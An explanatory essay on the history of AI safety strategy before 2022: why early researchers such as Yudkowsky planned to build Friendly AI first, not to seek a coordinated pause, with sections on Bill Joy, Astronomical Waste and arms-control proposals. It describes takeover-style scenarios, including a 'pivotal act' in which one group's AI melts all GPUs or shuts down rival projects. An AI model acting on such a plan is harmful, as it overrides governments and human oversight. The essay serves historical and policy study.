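# Did the AI safety field consider a coordinated pause before 2022, and why did it plan to build safe superintelligence instead?

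## What is being claimed, and what would count as having considered a pause?

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, above all human extinction. It formed in the early 2000s around a small group who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. For about twenty years, most of its members planned to work out how to build such a machine safely and to see it built before anyone built a dangerous one. Very few campaigned for an international agreement to stop or slow AI development.

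In a mid-2020s comment on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted much of the AI safety field's early discussion, the researcher Wei Dai found it remarkable that until 2022 the field had been "almost fully united" behind one strategy, "try to build safe ASI [artificial superintelligence], don't bother trying to coordinate a pause". Dai dated the end of this period to "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the field's most influential early writer. Apart from their own posts, Dai could recall only one earlier text that leaned towards a pause, a lukewarm 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik. Dai also ran several AI-assisted searches, but did not "fully trust the negative results", because the right keywords are hard to guess and some old pages may no longer be indexed.

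*Wei Dai's Shortform* lists the race to build a safe AI among Yudkowsky's harmful legacies to the field, and Dai recalls arguing against it from the beginning. Dai therefore has a stake in the field having been wrong, and is also an exception to the field's unity.

But other insiders describe something similar. In December 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* reported a notable lack of interest in the idea, while granting that its author had only "a one-person window" into a big community and that things might be different in Washington. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 specialists in 2023 and early 2024. Three of them thought the movement had underrated public opinion and policy, and McLean writes that for a long time most of the field considered governance a dead end. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research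 Institute (MIRI), a historically influential organisation that many of the interviewees criticised. Still, these separate observers agree on the broad pattern.

By contrast, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides today's field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want anyone to race.

### The machine in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Definitions vary in their details. McLean asked interviewees about "human-level AI", defined as a system that can do nearly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Several disliked this definition and answered a slightly different question.

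*The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's current views, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It adds that superintelligence would probably follow soon after human-level AI. If so, a government that waits for AGI before deciding about superintelligence may have very little time to decide.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. Early on, Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for humanity. The build-first strategy is to solve alignment, then have a Friendly AI running before anybody switches on an unfriendly one.

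### Who belonged to the field

There was hardly an AI safety field to be united in 2000. That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2013. They set out to create superintelligence as fast as possible because they assumed that a greater intelligence would have better morals. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption over the next few years, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Before then its members had little reason to want a pause, so Dai's twenty years fit the period from about 2003 better than the one from 2000.

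By 2010 the institute was no longer alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, LessWrong was running, and DeepMind, a company that aimed to build AGI, had just started in London. According to McLean, one of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, is on record as being largely motivated by safety.

Head counts for these years are scarce, but two figures are available. Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recounts that around 2011 Justin Shovelain, who was then working on strategy for the field, showed a memo to about two dozen people. When MIRI rethought its plans in early 2013, it consulted a little over twenty advisers. These figures don't measure the size of the field, but they suggest that a few dozen people did most of its strategic thinking.

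By 2020 the field was larger and much more mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, had brought in established computer scientists such as Stuart Russell. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, supplied staff and money. Much of the money came through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which *Timeline of AI safety* names as a key funder along with Elon Musk. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and DeepMind employed their own safety researchers. *What just happened?* dates a turn towards practical, experimental alignment work to about the time OpenAI began and Open Philanthropy became active.

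This growth makes Dai's observation more puzzling. A few dozen people who had read the same essays might well share one plan. But by 2020 the field was spread across universities, charities and companies, and many of its members had entered it in other ways. On Dai's account, it still produced no significant movement for a pause.

### A pause and its neighbours

A coordinated pause is an agreement among the main developers or states to stop or limit advanced AI development for a time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team now propose one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development can continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications. Because the parties do not trust one another, the proposal relies heavily on verification.

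Relinquishment means giving up a technology because it is too dangerous. A reader replying to Dai comes close to this position, suggesting that there may never be a right time to build a non-human AI more capable than humanity. Relinquishment can be hard to tell apart from a pause. The title of *What if we just didn't build AGI* sounds like relinquishment, but the proposal is to pause until people are far more confident that AGI would be safe.

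In a general slowdown, development continues more slowly. One example is the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's "Plan A", described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under it, the United States and China would prohibit the very rapid progress that could come from AI systems automating AI research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years.

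Regulation sets conditions on making or using AI without necessarily slowing its development. Adam Gleave, one of McLean's interviewees, wanted independent audits and a ban on deploying systems that fail certain safety criteria. A company that met the criteria could still work towards superintelligence as fast as it liked.

A voluntary halt by one developer doesn't bind any others. MIRI did something like this on a small scale. In 2017 it began a largely confidential research programme on new foundations for AI, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost faith in it and were looking for other plans. This had no effect on anyone else's research, but a participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* counts it in MIRI's favour, as proof that a small, careful team could drop a line of work it could not make safe.

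Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily stopping any. Ajeya Cotra described to McLean a version of this idea that applies to research. In Cotra's view, work that only makes AI systems more powerful is harmful, but work that greatly improves people's ability to understand and control them is worth doing even if it speeds up progress.

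MIRI's idea of a "pivotal act" also differs from a coordinated pause. A pivotal act is a single action, taken with the help of an advanced AI, that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* remembers offline talk at MIRI about melting all GPUs, the processors used to train AI. If it had worked, it would have stopped AI development everywhere, as a very strict pause would. But one group would have imposed the stop on the rest of the world, and MIRI thought at the time that doing so would require an aligned AGI. So people could spend years thinking about how to halt AI worldwide and hardly consider an agreement.

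Measured support for a pause depends on these distinctions. *AI #132 Part 2* reports a poll of Effective Altruism Forum users in which 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted to pause AI now in some form, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was met, and 31% preferred other regulation. Support for "a pause" in that group is 26% if only those who want one now are counted, 39% if those who never want AGI built are added, and 60% if those who favor a conditional pause are also included. Critics often blur these distinctions. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* presents heavy regulation, slower research and a forced halt as the aims of a single coalition, and calls the name "Pause AI" a euphemism.

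### Four levels of consideration

"Considered" is as slippery a word as "pause". Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. Someone mentioned the idea. Around 2011 Dai proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, who could then work on AI safety as adults, and meanwhile reducing the risks, "for example by attempting to delay all significant AI efforts". Delay is in the plan, in a parenthesis, with no word on who would do the delaying or how.
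2. Someone analysed it, by asking who would have to agree, how they could check on each other and what would make the agreement fail. A reasoned rejection counts. So does an argument that the obstacles are smaller than people suppose, such as Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, who asks what exactly the difficulty is when several of the people racing say themselves that AI is a huge and imminent danger.
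3. Someone advocated it, telling other people that they ought to bring a pause about.
4. Someone gave it people and money. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes what this looks like now: a conference of the campaign group PauseAI, with lobbying training, meetings and a protest, and local organisers who keep going back to their representatives.

The levels don't have to come in order. For example, a campaign can hire staff before anyone has worked out how to verify a treaty. It is also possible for a scholar to analyse a treaty for years without recommending it.

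One reader told Dai that the question hardly makes sense for the early years, because nobody was racing and there was little to pause. Dai replied that the field could have prepared in several ways, including admitting that alignment research might fail, discussing obstacles to a pause in advance, persuading prominent AI researchers of the danger early, and building up money, people and institutions for a later effort. The reader responded that the field had done several of these things, citing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's work with leading researchers.

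Both have a point, and much depends on what counts as considering a pause. If any work that would have made a pause easier counts, the field was considering one by 2015 at the latest. But most of that work also served the build-first strategy, which needed worried researchers and well-funded institutions just as much. The work is better evidence that the field considered a pause when the people doing it had a pause in mind.

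### "Never considered" and "never advocated"

Dai's claim is mainly about the third and fourth levels. It is easily confused with the much stronger claim that nobody thought of a pause, which would need a different explanation, perhaps a blind spot or a culture that steered people away from politics. If people thought of a pause but judged it hopeless, their beliefs about technology and governments are the likely explanation. They may also have favoured a pause but kept quiet, for fear of drawing attention to AI or of looking foolish.

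At least one person, a commenter replying to Dai, describes the middle case. They report having believed since the early 1990s that no pause long enough to be useful could be achieved, and suppose that plenty of others thought the same. People who believe this don't campaign for a pause, and often don't write about it either.

The surviving record is also a better test of whether people advocated a pause than of whether they privately considered one, because advocates want an audience and tend to leave public traces. When Dai asked whether anyone remembered other examples, readers offered only a 2017 internal MIRI document of debatable relevance, an anonymous questioner in November 2021, and two essays from 2022. Their replies are fairly good evidence that public advocacy was rare, at least among the people LessWrong readers would remember, but much weaker evidence about private thought.

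Much of the private record is unavailable. McLean did the interviews partly because many of the field's opinions "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years. Shovelain wrote a memo arguing for enhancing human intelligence before building AI, and according to Shovelain, most of its two dozen readers agreed or nearly agreed. Dai recalls no online discussion of the memo afterwards and does not know what became of it. If Shovelain's report is accurate, much of the field's inner circle was once open to enhancing human intelligence first, but there is little public record of this.

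Searching does not fully fix this, even for published work. *What if we just didn't build AGI* was already in final review when its author found many older posts making the same case.

People's memories are not much more reliable. Participants in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* disagree about whether MIRI, the field's best-known organisation, ever planned to build a world-changing AI itself, which was a central question of its strategy. They also remember Yudkowsky's view of human enhancement differently. Dai cites a published passage in which Yudkowsky considered putting enhancement first and decided against it. Dai thinks the passage probably swayed many people who deferred to Yudkowsky. Another participant, who was following the field at the time, does not recall the passage and had the impression that Yudkowsky approved of enhancement and was simply working on something else.

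## Why did the founders plan to build superintelligence rather than prevent it?

The founders of the Singularity Institute still planned to create superintelligence after concluding that it might kill everyone. According to their writings from the 2000s, they did so mainly because they thought that nobody could stop the technology and that waiting would make it more dangerous. They also badly wanted the benefits a good superintelligence could provide.

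### From building it fast to building it safely

The institute was already turning towards safety in 2001, though the change is usually dated to about 2003. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, classed AI as an existential risk, Bostrom's term for something that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most probable of eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. Yudkowsky responded to the risk with a nearly book-length design for an AI that would stay benevolent while it improved itself.

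At this point Yudkowsky expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as building the rest of it, so he thought a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one.

Three years later the problem looked much harder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described "the hard part" as finding a goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The institute still planned to raise money, find people, solve the technical problems and start a superintelligence before anyone else built a system that could merely improve itself.

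In 2000 the institute aimed to bring about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves leave human intelligence far behind. By 2010 its aim had changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, said the institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from such an explosion.

The early designs did include pauses, but only in the AI's own operation. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that had made, say, 50,000 improvements to itself without supervision would slow down and call its programmers. At 51,000 it would stop until they arrived. The 2004 essay likewise proposed that a young AI suspend itself or shut down safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict. But Yudkowsky took the speed of rival projects as given, and he wanted any controlled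 ascent to be quick because a careless rival might otherwise overtake the careful project.

### The case against stopping in 2001

*Creating Friendly AI* also has a policy chapter, which marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. Selective support means trying to speed up development of the technology you prefer. Unlike a ban, it does some good even if few people join in.

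The argument against relinquishment was partly a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that "we" must give up certain technologies. Yudkowsky objected to the "we" because he thought humanity was nowhere near united enough to do this. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would still keep getting cheaper and faster, putting AI within reach of countries outside the agreement, then smaller factions, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He added that anyone who thought the world could halt progress in computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

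Yudkowsky also thought that delay would be harmful. As computing power grows, people need less insight to create an AI, but just as much to make one friendly. A longer wait would therefore allow more people to build an AI without understanding how to make it safe. Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough to run an AI.

A failed attempt at a ban would be worse than no attempt. It would drive research out of public view, stop ideas about safety from spreading through universities, and put groups that cared less about safety in the lead. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a regulation that would guarantee a friendly AI and also let a court check whether people had followed it. He expected Congress to prefer crude restraints that would not work.

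By the middle of 2001, Yudkowsky, the most influential writer in the field, had considered a worldwide halt and given reasons for rejecting it. His analysis covered only a few pages, and some of it was about the psychology of people who advocated relinquishment. He wrote that they were flinching from a frightening idea and satisfying an urge to meddle.

The reasoning was stronger against a permanent ban that did nothing about computing power than against other kinds of agreement. Nuclear abolition is a demanding comparison because it asks states to give up weapons they already own. An agreement not to build something new more closely resembles the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, which have had some success. The argument that computers would keep improving is also weaker against an agreement that restricts computing power, such as the one MIRI's own governance researchers now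 propose. Yudkowsky considered restricting computing power but dismissed the idea in a couple of sentences.

### What the founders hoped for

Most of the institute's early audience were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of the human mind. In a 2006 email, *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky sent drafts of two papers on catastrophic risk to the discussion lists of the World Transhumanist Association and the Extropy Institute, another transhumanist group, as well as to lists about AI and the Singularity.

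The founders hoped for enormous benefits from superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky summed up friendliness partly as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". In one scenario, a friendly superintelligence offers every living person a choice between staying on Earth and becoming a digital mind with a six-billionth share of the solar system. Yudkowsky saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to become superintelligent as fast as possible.

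The founders also expected a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from all other dangers. They worried a great deal about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom and perhaps copy themselves. Yudkowsky argued that people should face AI first, because a friendly AI would greatly help them deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not help make AI friendly. He later extended the argument to other dangers. To last a million years, he argued, humanity would have to bring the yearly risk from each danger close to zero, and human institutions have never been that competent. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but came close to it in 1962. He thought humanity would eventually have to become smarter or die out.

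These values help explain why relinquishment had so little appeal. Someone who expects superintelligence to end death and war will see a permanent ban as a disaster in itself. The same values explain much less about a temporary pause. A transhumanist who thought twenty more years of preparation would make a good outcome much more likely would have a strong reason to wait, unless they expected to die in the meantime. The published case against stopping also relied mainly on claims about feasibility. Yudkowsky even wrote in 2006 that not building a hostile AI in the first place was "excellent advice".

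The founders' values may still have affected how hard anyone looked for a way to prevent superintelligence. *Creating Friendly AI* calls opponents of technology "Luddites" and expects public opposition to AI to come from "a technophobic panic reaction". People who saw their opponents this way were unlikely to spend years designing a treaty with them. But this is an inference from tone, and we can't tell from the documents what the founders would have concluded if their hopes had been different.

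### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2006) made the fullest case for building first in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The chapter sorts ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate.

A local strategy needs only enough determination, talent and money in one place to do a particular job. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the states in the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, because one person or small group can make it fail catastrophically by refusing to cooperate. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable and complained that people kept proposing them. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes worked, but only after decades, with much luck and several people's entire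 careers. Raising a hundred million dollars was also hard, he thought, but vastly easier than achieving global political change.

Which strategy can work depends on what AI turns out to be like. If the first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and many friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones, then it is enough for most AIs to be friendly, and ordinary laws can help. Yudkowsky mentioned laws that would require researchers to report publicly how they intended to make their AIs friendly, and penalise those whose systems caused harm.

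But Yudkowsky thought that an AI's intelligence would probably jump sharply at some point. That would produce a "first-mover effect", in which the fate of humanity depends mainly on the first mind to cross some key threshold, even if its lead is tiny. In one example, an AI works out how proteins fold three days before its rival does and invents nanotechnology six hours before, which is enough to shut the rival down.

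With the first-mover effect in place, the argument for building first goes roughly like this:

1. A single unfriendly AI that passes the threshold could destroy humanity.
2. A worldwide halt fails if any group able to build such an AI breaks it, and sooner or later one will.
3. So a halt needs unanimous cooperation, which is impossible.
4. If the first AI to pass the threshold is friendly, it can prevent hostile AIs from appearing or from doing harm.
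5. One talented and well-funded team could build that AI, provided that somebody can solve the problem of making it friendly.
6. So people who want humanity to survive should try to make sure that the first AI is friendly.

This is why the chapter says that halting or relinquishing a technology tends to need an "impossible unanimous strategy". Building a friendly AI is the only option on the list that one group can carry out alone. The builders would have to succeed at the first attempt, before anybody else built an AI to a lower standard, and the chapter calls the technical challenge extremely difficult. Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed if no friendly AI could stop people from building more AIs and a single hostile one could still destroy humanity. Someone would eventually build a hostile one, just as a person who keeps dealing cards from a deck eventually deals the ace of clubs.

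As applied to a pause, the argument is weakest where it moves from "sooner or later" to "impossible". Even if someone will eventually build a dangerous AI, it matters a lot whether that takes two years or forty. A team facing an extremely difficult problem would benefit from the extra time even if the agreement eventually broke down. The chapter itself allows for this, because it classes *slowing* a dangerous technology as a difficult majoritarian strategy and only halting it as impossible. A coordinated pause lies somewhere between slowing and halting, depending on how many groups could build a dangerous AI while the main developers held back.

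So Yudkowsky's categories did not rule out an agreement to buy time, but they did give a small organisation a reason to spend its effort elsewhere. For an institute with a handful of staff in 2006, that seems a sensible division of labour, since a few people can make progress on a research problem but can hardly lobby the world. It is a much weaker reason for a field that, fifteen years later, included universities, companies and large donors. And if a political movement needs decades, as the chapter says, that is a reason for somebody to start early.

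The chapter applies similar reasoning to making people smarter before anyone builds AI, the alternative that Dai and Shovelain favoured. Yudkowsky compared this to making a bird as big and fast as a Boeing 747, when building the aircraft from scratch would be easier. Biology might be too slow, regulators might refuse to approve the experiments, and an enhanced person might go mad or build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky did not claim much confidence in any of this and offered to change jobs if a safer and easier route turned up. The main objection was that, if AI was naturally the easier of the two technologies, people who put off work on Friendly AI until enhanced humans arrived might find that somebody else had already built an unfriendly one.

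### "Astronomical Waste" and the value of waiting

Meanwhile, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had made an argument that seemed to favour great patience. Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could fill the reachable universe with an immense number of happy lives, so every year before it starts to expand wastes an immense amount of potential happiness. Yet he concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible, should prioritise safety over rapid technological progress. By safety he meant the probability that humanity eventually expands into space at all. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

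A simplified calculation shows where a number like this comes from. Let *T* be the number of years for which a space-faring civilisation could flourish, and assume that each year is worth the same. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to create it. A delay of *d* years loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the total. If the delay also raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, it is worth having as long as

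(*p* + 0.01) × (1 − *d*/*T*) > *p*,

which means that *d* must be less than 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is only one billion years and humanity already had a 99% chance of surviving, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. If the chance was 50%, the longest worthwhile delay is almost 20 million years. A pause of ten or even a hundred years is negligible in comparison.

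Nobody used the argument to demand a pause, partly because the calculation assumes that waiting makes humanity safer, and the founders thought the opposite. They expected computers to improve during a delay while other dangers remained. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and nanotechnology together carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a friendly superintelligence would remove that risk, then a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, cancelling the one-point gain in the example. The longest worthwhile delay falls from 10 million years to about ten. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the argument supports a pause only for someone who already believes that a pause would reduce the total risk.

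Readers also took a more general message from the essay. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) took its message to be that philanthropists should mainly work to prevent disasters that could cause extinction. Research on how to make AI safe fits that description as well as a campaign for a treaty does. The meaning of the essay's title changed too. Bostrom had coined the phrase for the loss caused by delay, but according to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who cite it in support of protecting the long-term future usually mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, or does so badly. In this later use, the essay became a general reason to care about extinction, and its conclusion about how long a delay would be acceptable was overlooked.

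The conclusion also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. On a "person-affecting" view, only people who are alive now or will exist anyway count, so waiting looks much worse. Many people alive today will die during a long delay, and the benefit to billions who might live millions of years from now would not offset those deaths.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out what follows from this view. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everybody now alive will otherwise die anyway. In the simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of existing people even if the risk of catastrophe is as high as about 97%. At that level of risk, survivors would have to live more than thirty times as long as they otherwise would, so the result depends almost entirely on AI ending ageing. More elaborate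 models allow for progress in safety research and for extra years of life mattering less to people who already have many. In these models, the best strategy is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and counts Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for it. But Bostrom did not present the paper as a complete answer. In the preface to the LessWrong version, he says he left an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for later work, which might never appear. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told one critic that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, though it may be part of a better one.

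Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that a person's attitude to delay can depend almost entirely on whose lives they count, even if they fully accept the danger, though it cannot show what people were thinking twenty years earlier. Early transhumanists cared about the distant future, which should have made them patient, but many also hoped to escape death themselves, which should have made them impatient. Their published arguments against stopping did not openly rely on that hope, so it is hard to know how much it influenced them. One reader of Bostrom's paper thinks that it still breaks a taboo on LessWrong to point out how much a pause could harm people now alive. If so, people who were impatient for that reason may have kept it to themselves.

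### The pivotal act

In the first-mover argument, the friendly AI would stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would act as a kind of operating system for the solar system, leaving people free to do as they liked unless they tried to hurt somebody. In the 2004 version of the plan, the AI would have to work out the wishes of humanity as a whole and act on them. The later version, the pivotal act, is much less demanding because the AI has to carry out only one task safely. People can then decide without hurry what to do next.

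This made the technical problem smaller, but not the political one. One critic on LessWrong, looking back at the early field, describes MIRI as thoroughly uncooperative. The critic says MIRI trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and that its plan would probably have ended with some governments losing their power.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at MIRI, argued against the idea in a LessWrong post in April 2022. Critch's main concern was that such a plan does harm long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. An organisation that means to shut down all other AI projects by force gives their developers good reason to fear it, and makes cooperation on safety harder. Critch thought it reasonable to believe that the world needs some decisive change to end the danger, but did not think this meant that one team with a powerful AI had to bring it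 about. Many institutions, including governments, might achieve the same result together. According to the critic of MIRI's early plans, Critch also complained that year that even two copies of MIRI would not have cooperated with each other.

Defenders of building first have since answered this kind of criticism. One, an alignment researcher, says that "racing" means solving the alignment problem as fast as possible and has nothing to do with beating other people, so people can race and also try to ban unfriendly AI. The researcher adds that even a nearly ideal political outcome would only buy time, and that the final solution has to come from technical research.

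This is a fair reply as a description of what somebody could do today, and the critic accepted that the researcher's own work had avoided the mistake. It is less convincing as a defence of the early plan, because Yudkowsky's 2004 essay explicitly discusses finishing before anyone else, and the argument of the 2006 chapter depends on who crosses the threshold first. The reply also doesn't remove Critch's worry, because other developers and governments would respond to what they believed the group intended, however cooperative it seemed to its own members.

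The only remaining argument for the pivotal act is the old claim that no agreement could hold. If that is true, a stop imposed by one group may be the only kind available, and it is worth the resentment it causes. But if an agreement was possible, the plan itself made it harder to reach, since few governments would negotiate in good faith with people who were preparing to overrule them.

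## Who called for slowing or stopping AI before 2022?

More people proposed stopping AI before 2022 than Dai could recall. Most of them were outside the AI safety field, including a software engineer, an environmental writer and a historian. People in the field studied several of the same ideas but rarely recommended them.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the idea of slowing or stopping AI back to Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that humans should immediately declare "war to the death" on machines because machines would otherwise destroy humans. The modern argument began with Bill Joy.

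### Bill Joy and his critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might all produce things that copy themselves, so that a single accident or attack could spread without limit. He thought computers might be powerful enough for human-level machines by 2030. The only realistic answer he saw was relinquishment, including limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

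Joy modeled enforcement on the ban on biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before a 1972 treaty outlawed them. He thought the new technologies would need a similar inspection system on a far larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to inspectors, presumably in return for new protections for their intellectual property. Scientists would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary.

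Joy admitted that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons. Military nuclear work was reasonably separate from civilian work, and instruments could detect tests by their radioactivity, whereas the new technologies were mostly commercial. He also wanted the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to take up the subject with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He thought Pugwash had started about fifteen years too late. On the scale of mention, analysis, advocacy and organised effort, Joy reached advocacy, supported by a fair amount of analysis.

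The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to the dangers and shared his fears. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, rejected giving up any broad field of technology. He argued that nanotechnology, for instance, results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, so nobody could cancel it like a single project. Abandoning it would deny treatments to sick people and drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have it. Giving up technological progress would also be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, a phrase he also used in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*.

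Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up specific dangerous practices while the rest of a field continues. One example was a proposed guideline against building nanotechnological devices that can reproduce in the natural environment. He took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. Defences had kept the damage from them to less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat.

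None of Kurzweil's fine-grained examples concerned AI, and viruses are a weak comparison for superintelligence. Antivirus software improved because its makers survived each attack and learned from it, but people might not get a second try against a hostile superintelligence. In later work, Kurzweil doubted that fine-grained limits would be enough for AGI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought the best hope for the time being was to encourage good values in society so that the machines would adopt them.

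The philosopher Max More had already gone further in May, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would never agree to it, and thought that partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people. He therefore argued that open societies should speed up. He granted that runaway, unfriendly AI was a real danger but said that trying to prevent AI altogether would be futile.

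More also thought relinquishment would be wrong even if it worked. He described ageing as the extinction of humanity one person at a time. Even if holding back improved the odds of survival, he wrote, "that would not make it the most ethical choice" for people who value knowledge and progress. Yudkowsky's published case against stopping rested mostly on feasibility, whereas More, a leading transhumanist, openly put other values above survival. More did not work on AI safety, but he and Yudkowsky wrote for some of the same readers.

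Michael Dertouzos, an MIT computer scientist, objected for a different reason. He did not believe that faster chips would make machines smarter, and he asked how anyone could judge inventions in advance when people still could not tell whether cars had been good or bad for society. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, posted excerpts from his reply under the mock heading "relinquishment-regarded-as-harmful".

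Kurzweil and More argued against a ban on whole fields of knowledge, which was the easiest part of Joy's essay to attack. Neither discussed the inspections he had proposed. Yudkowsky did much the same in his 2001 policy chapter.

### Inside the field, 2009 to 2012

Carl Shulman, who was working with the Singularity Institute, examined arms control for AGI in a 2009 paper. By Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, he asked what would make an agreement easier or harder to reach, and saw some reasons for hope. AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual, and early AI systems could help with verification by searching mass surveillance data for signs of secret projects. In another paper he suggested using machines as inspectors. Unlike a human inspector, a machine that can report only treaty violations might have unlimited access to a country's laboratories without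 revealing the country's secrets.

But an agreement that depends on machine inspectors can begin only when such machines exist, and by then several countries may be close to building the systems they want to ban. Mark Gubrud, who introduced the term "artificial general intelligence", also thought automation could make countries more self-reliant and so less inclined to cooperate. He still favoured arms control, with intrusive inspections and eventually a single international security system. Shulman's paper, the first sustained analysis of a treaty from inside the field, went no further than the second level.

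In 2011, Dai suggested only in passing that AI could be delayed while a generation of geniuses grew up. The idea of delay came up again the next year, when Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, began a series of posts on strategy. *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) listed several possible interventions: raising awareness, forming a team to build Friendly AI, differential technological development and research on confining an AGI. Slowing AI was not among them, but the post also listed questions from a workshop held after the institute's 2011 conference, including how difficult it would be to stabilise the world "so we can work on Friendly AI slowly".

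In the comments, a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute went through the list and answered that question, "Very." The researcher thought attempts to stop people building dangerous AIs were unlikely to succeed, while offers to help companies make their AIs safer might work. One way to help was to steer developers towards "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and the researcher saw no drawback in this. Another commenter, probably Dai, replied that there might be one if the right thing was to "push them to not build an AGI at all". Someone else added that safety guidelines for oracles could make it harder to argue against building AGI, because developers might think following the guidelines had solved the problem.

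The researcher answered that just getting developers to admit there might be safety issues was more than 90% of the battle. The exchange took up only a few lines in a comment thread, but it contained a dispute that would matter a great deal later, over whether helping developers to be safer weakens the case for asking them to stop.

Two other authors proposed restricting hardware. In a 2012 draft, Anthony Berglas predicted that AI would "kill our grandchildren" and called on governments to halt AGI research and outlaw the production of more powerful computers. He also wanted existing processors destroyed and new ones made less powerful. His proposal was as drastic as any made after 2022. But he later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively or otherwise prevent AGI.

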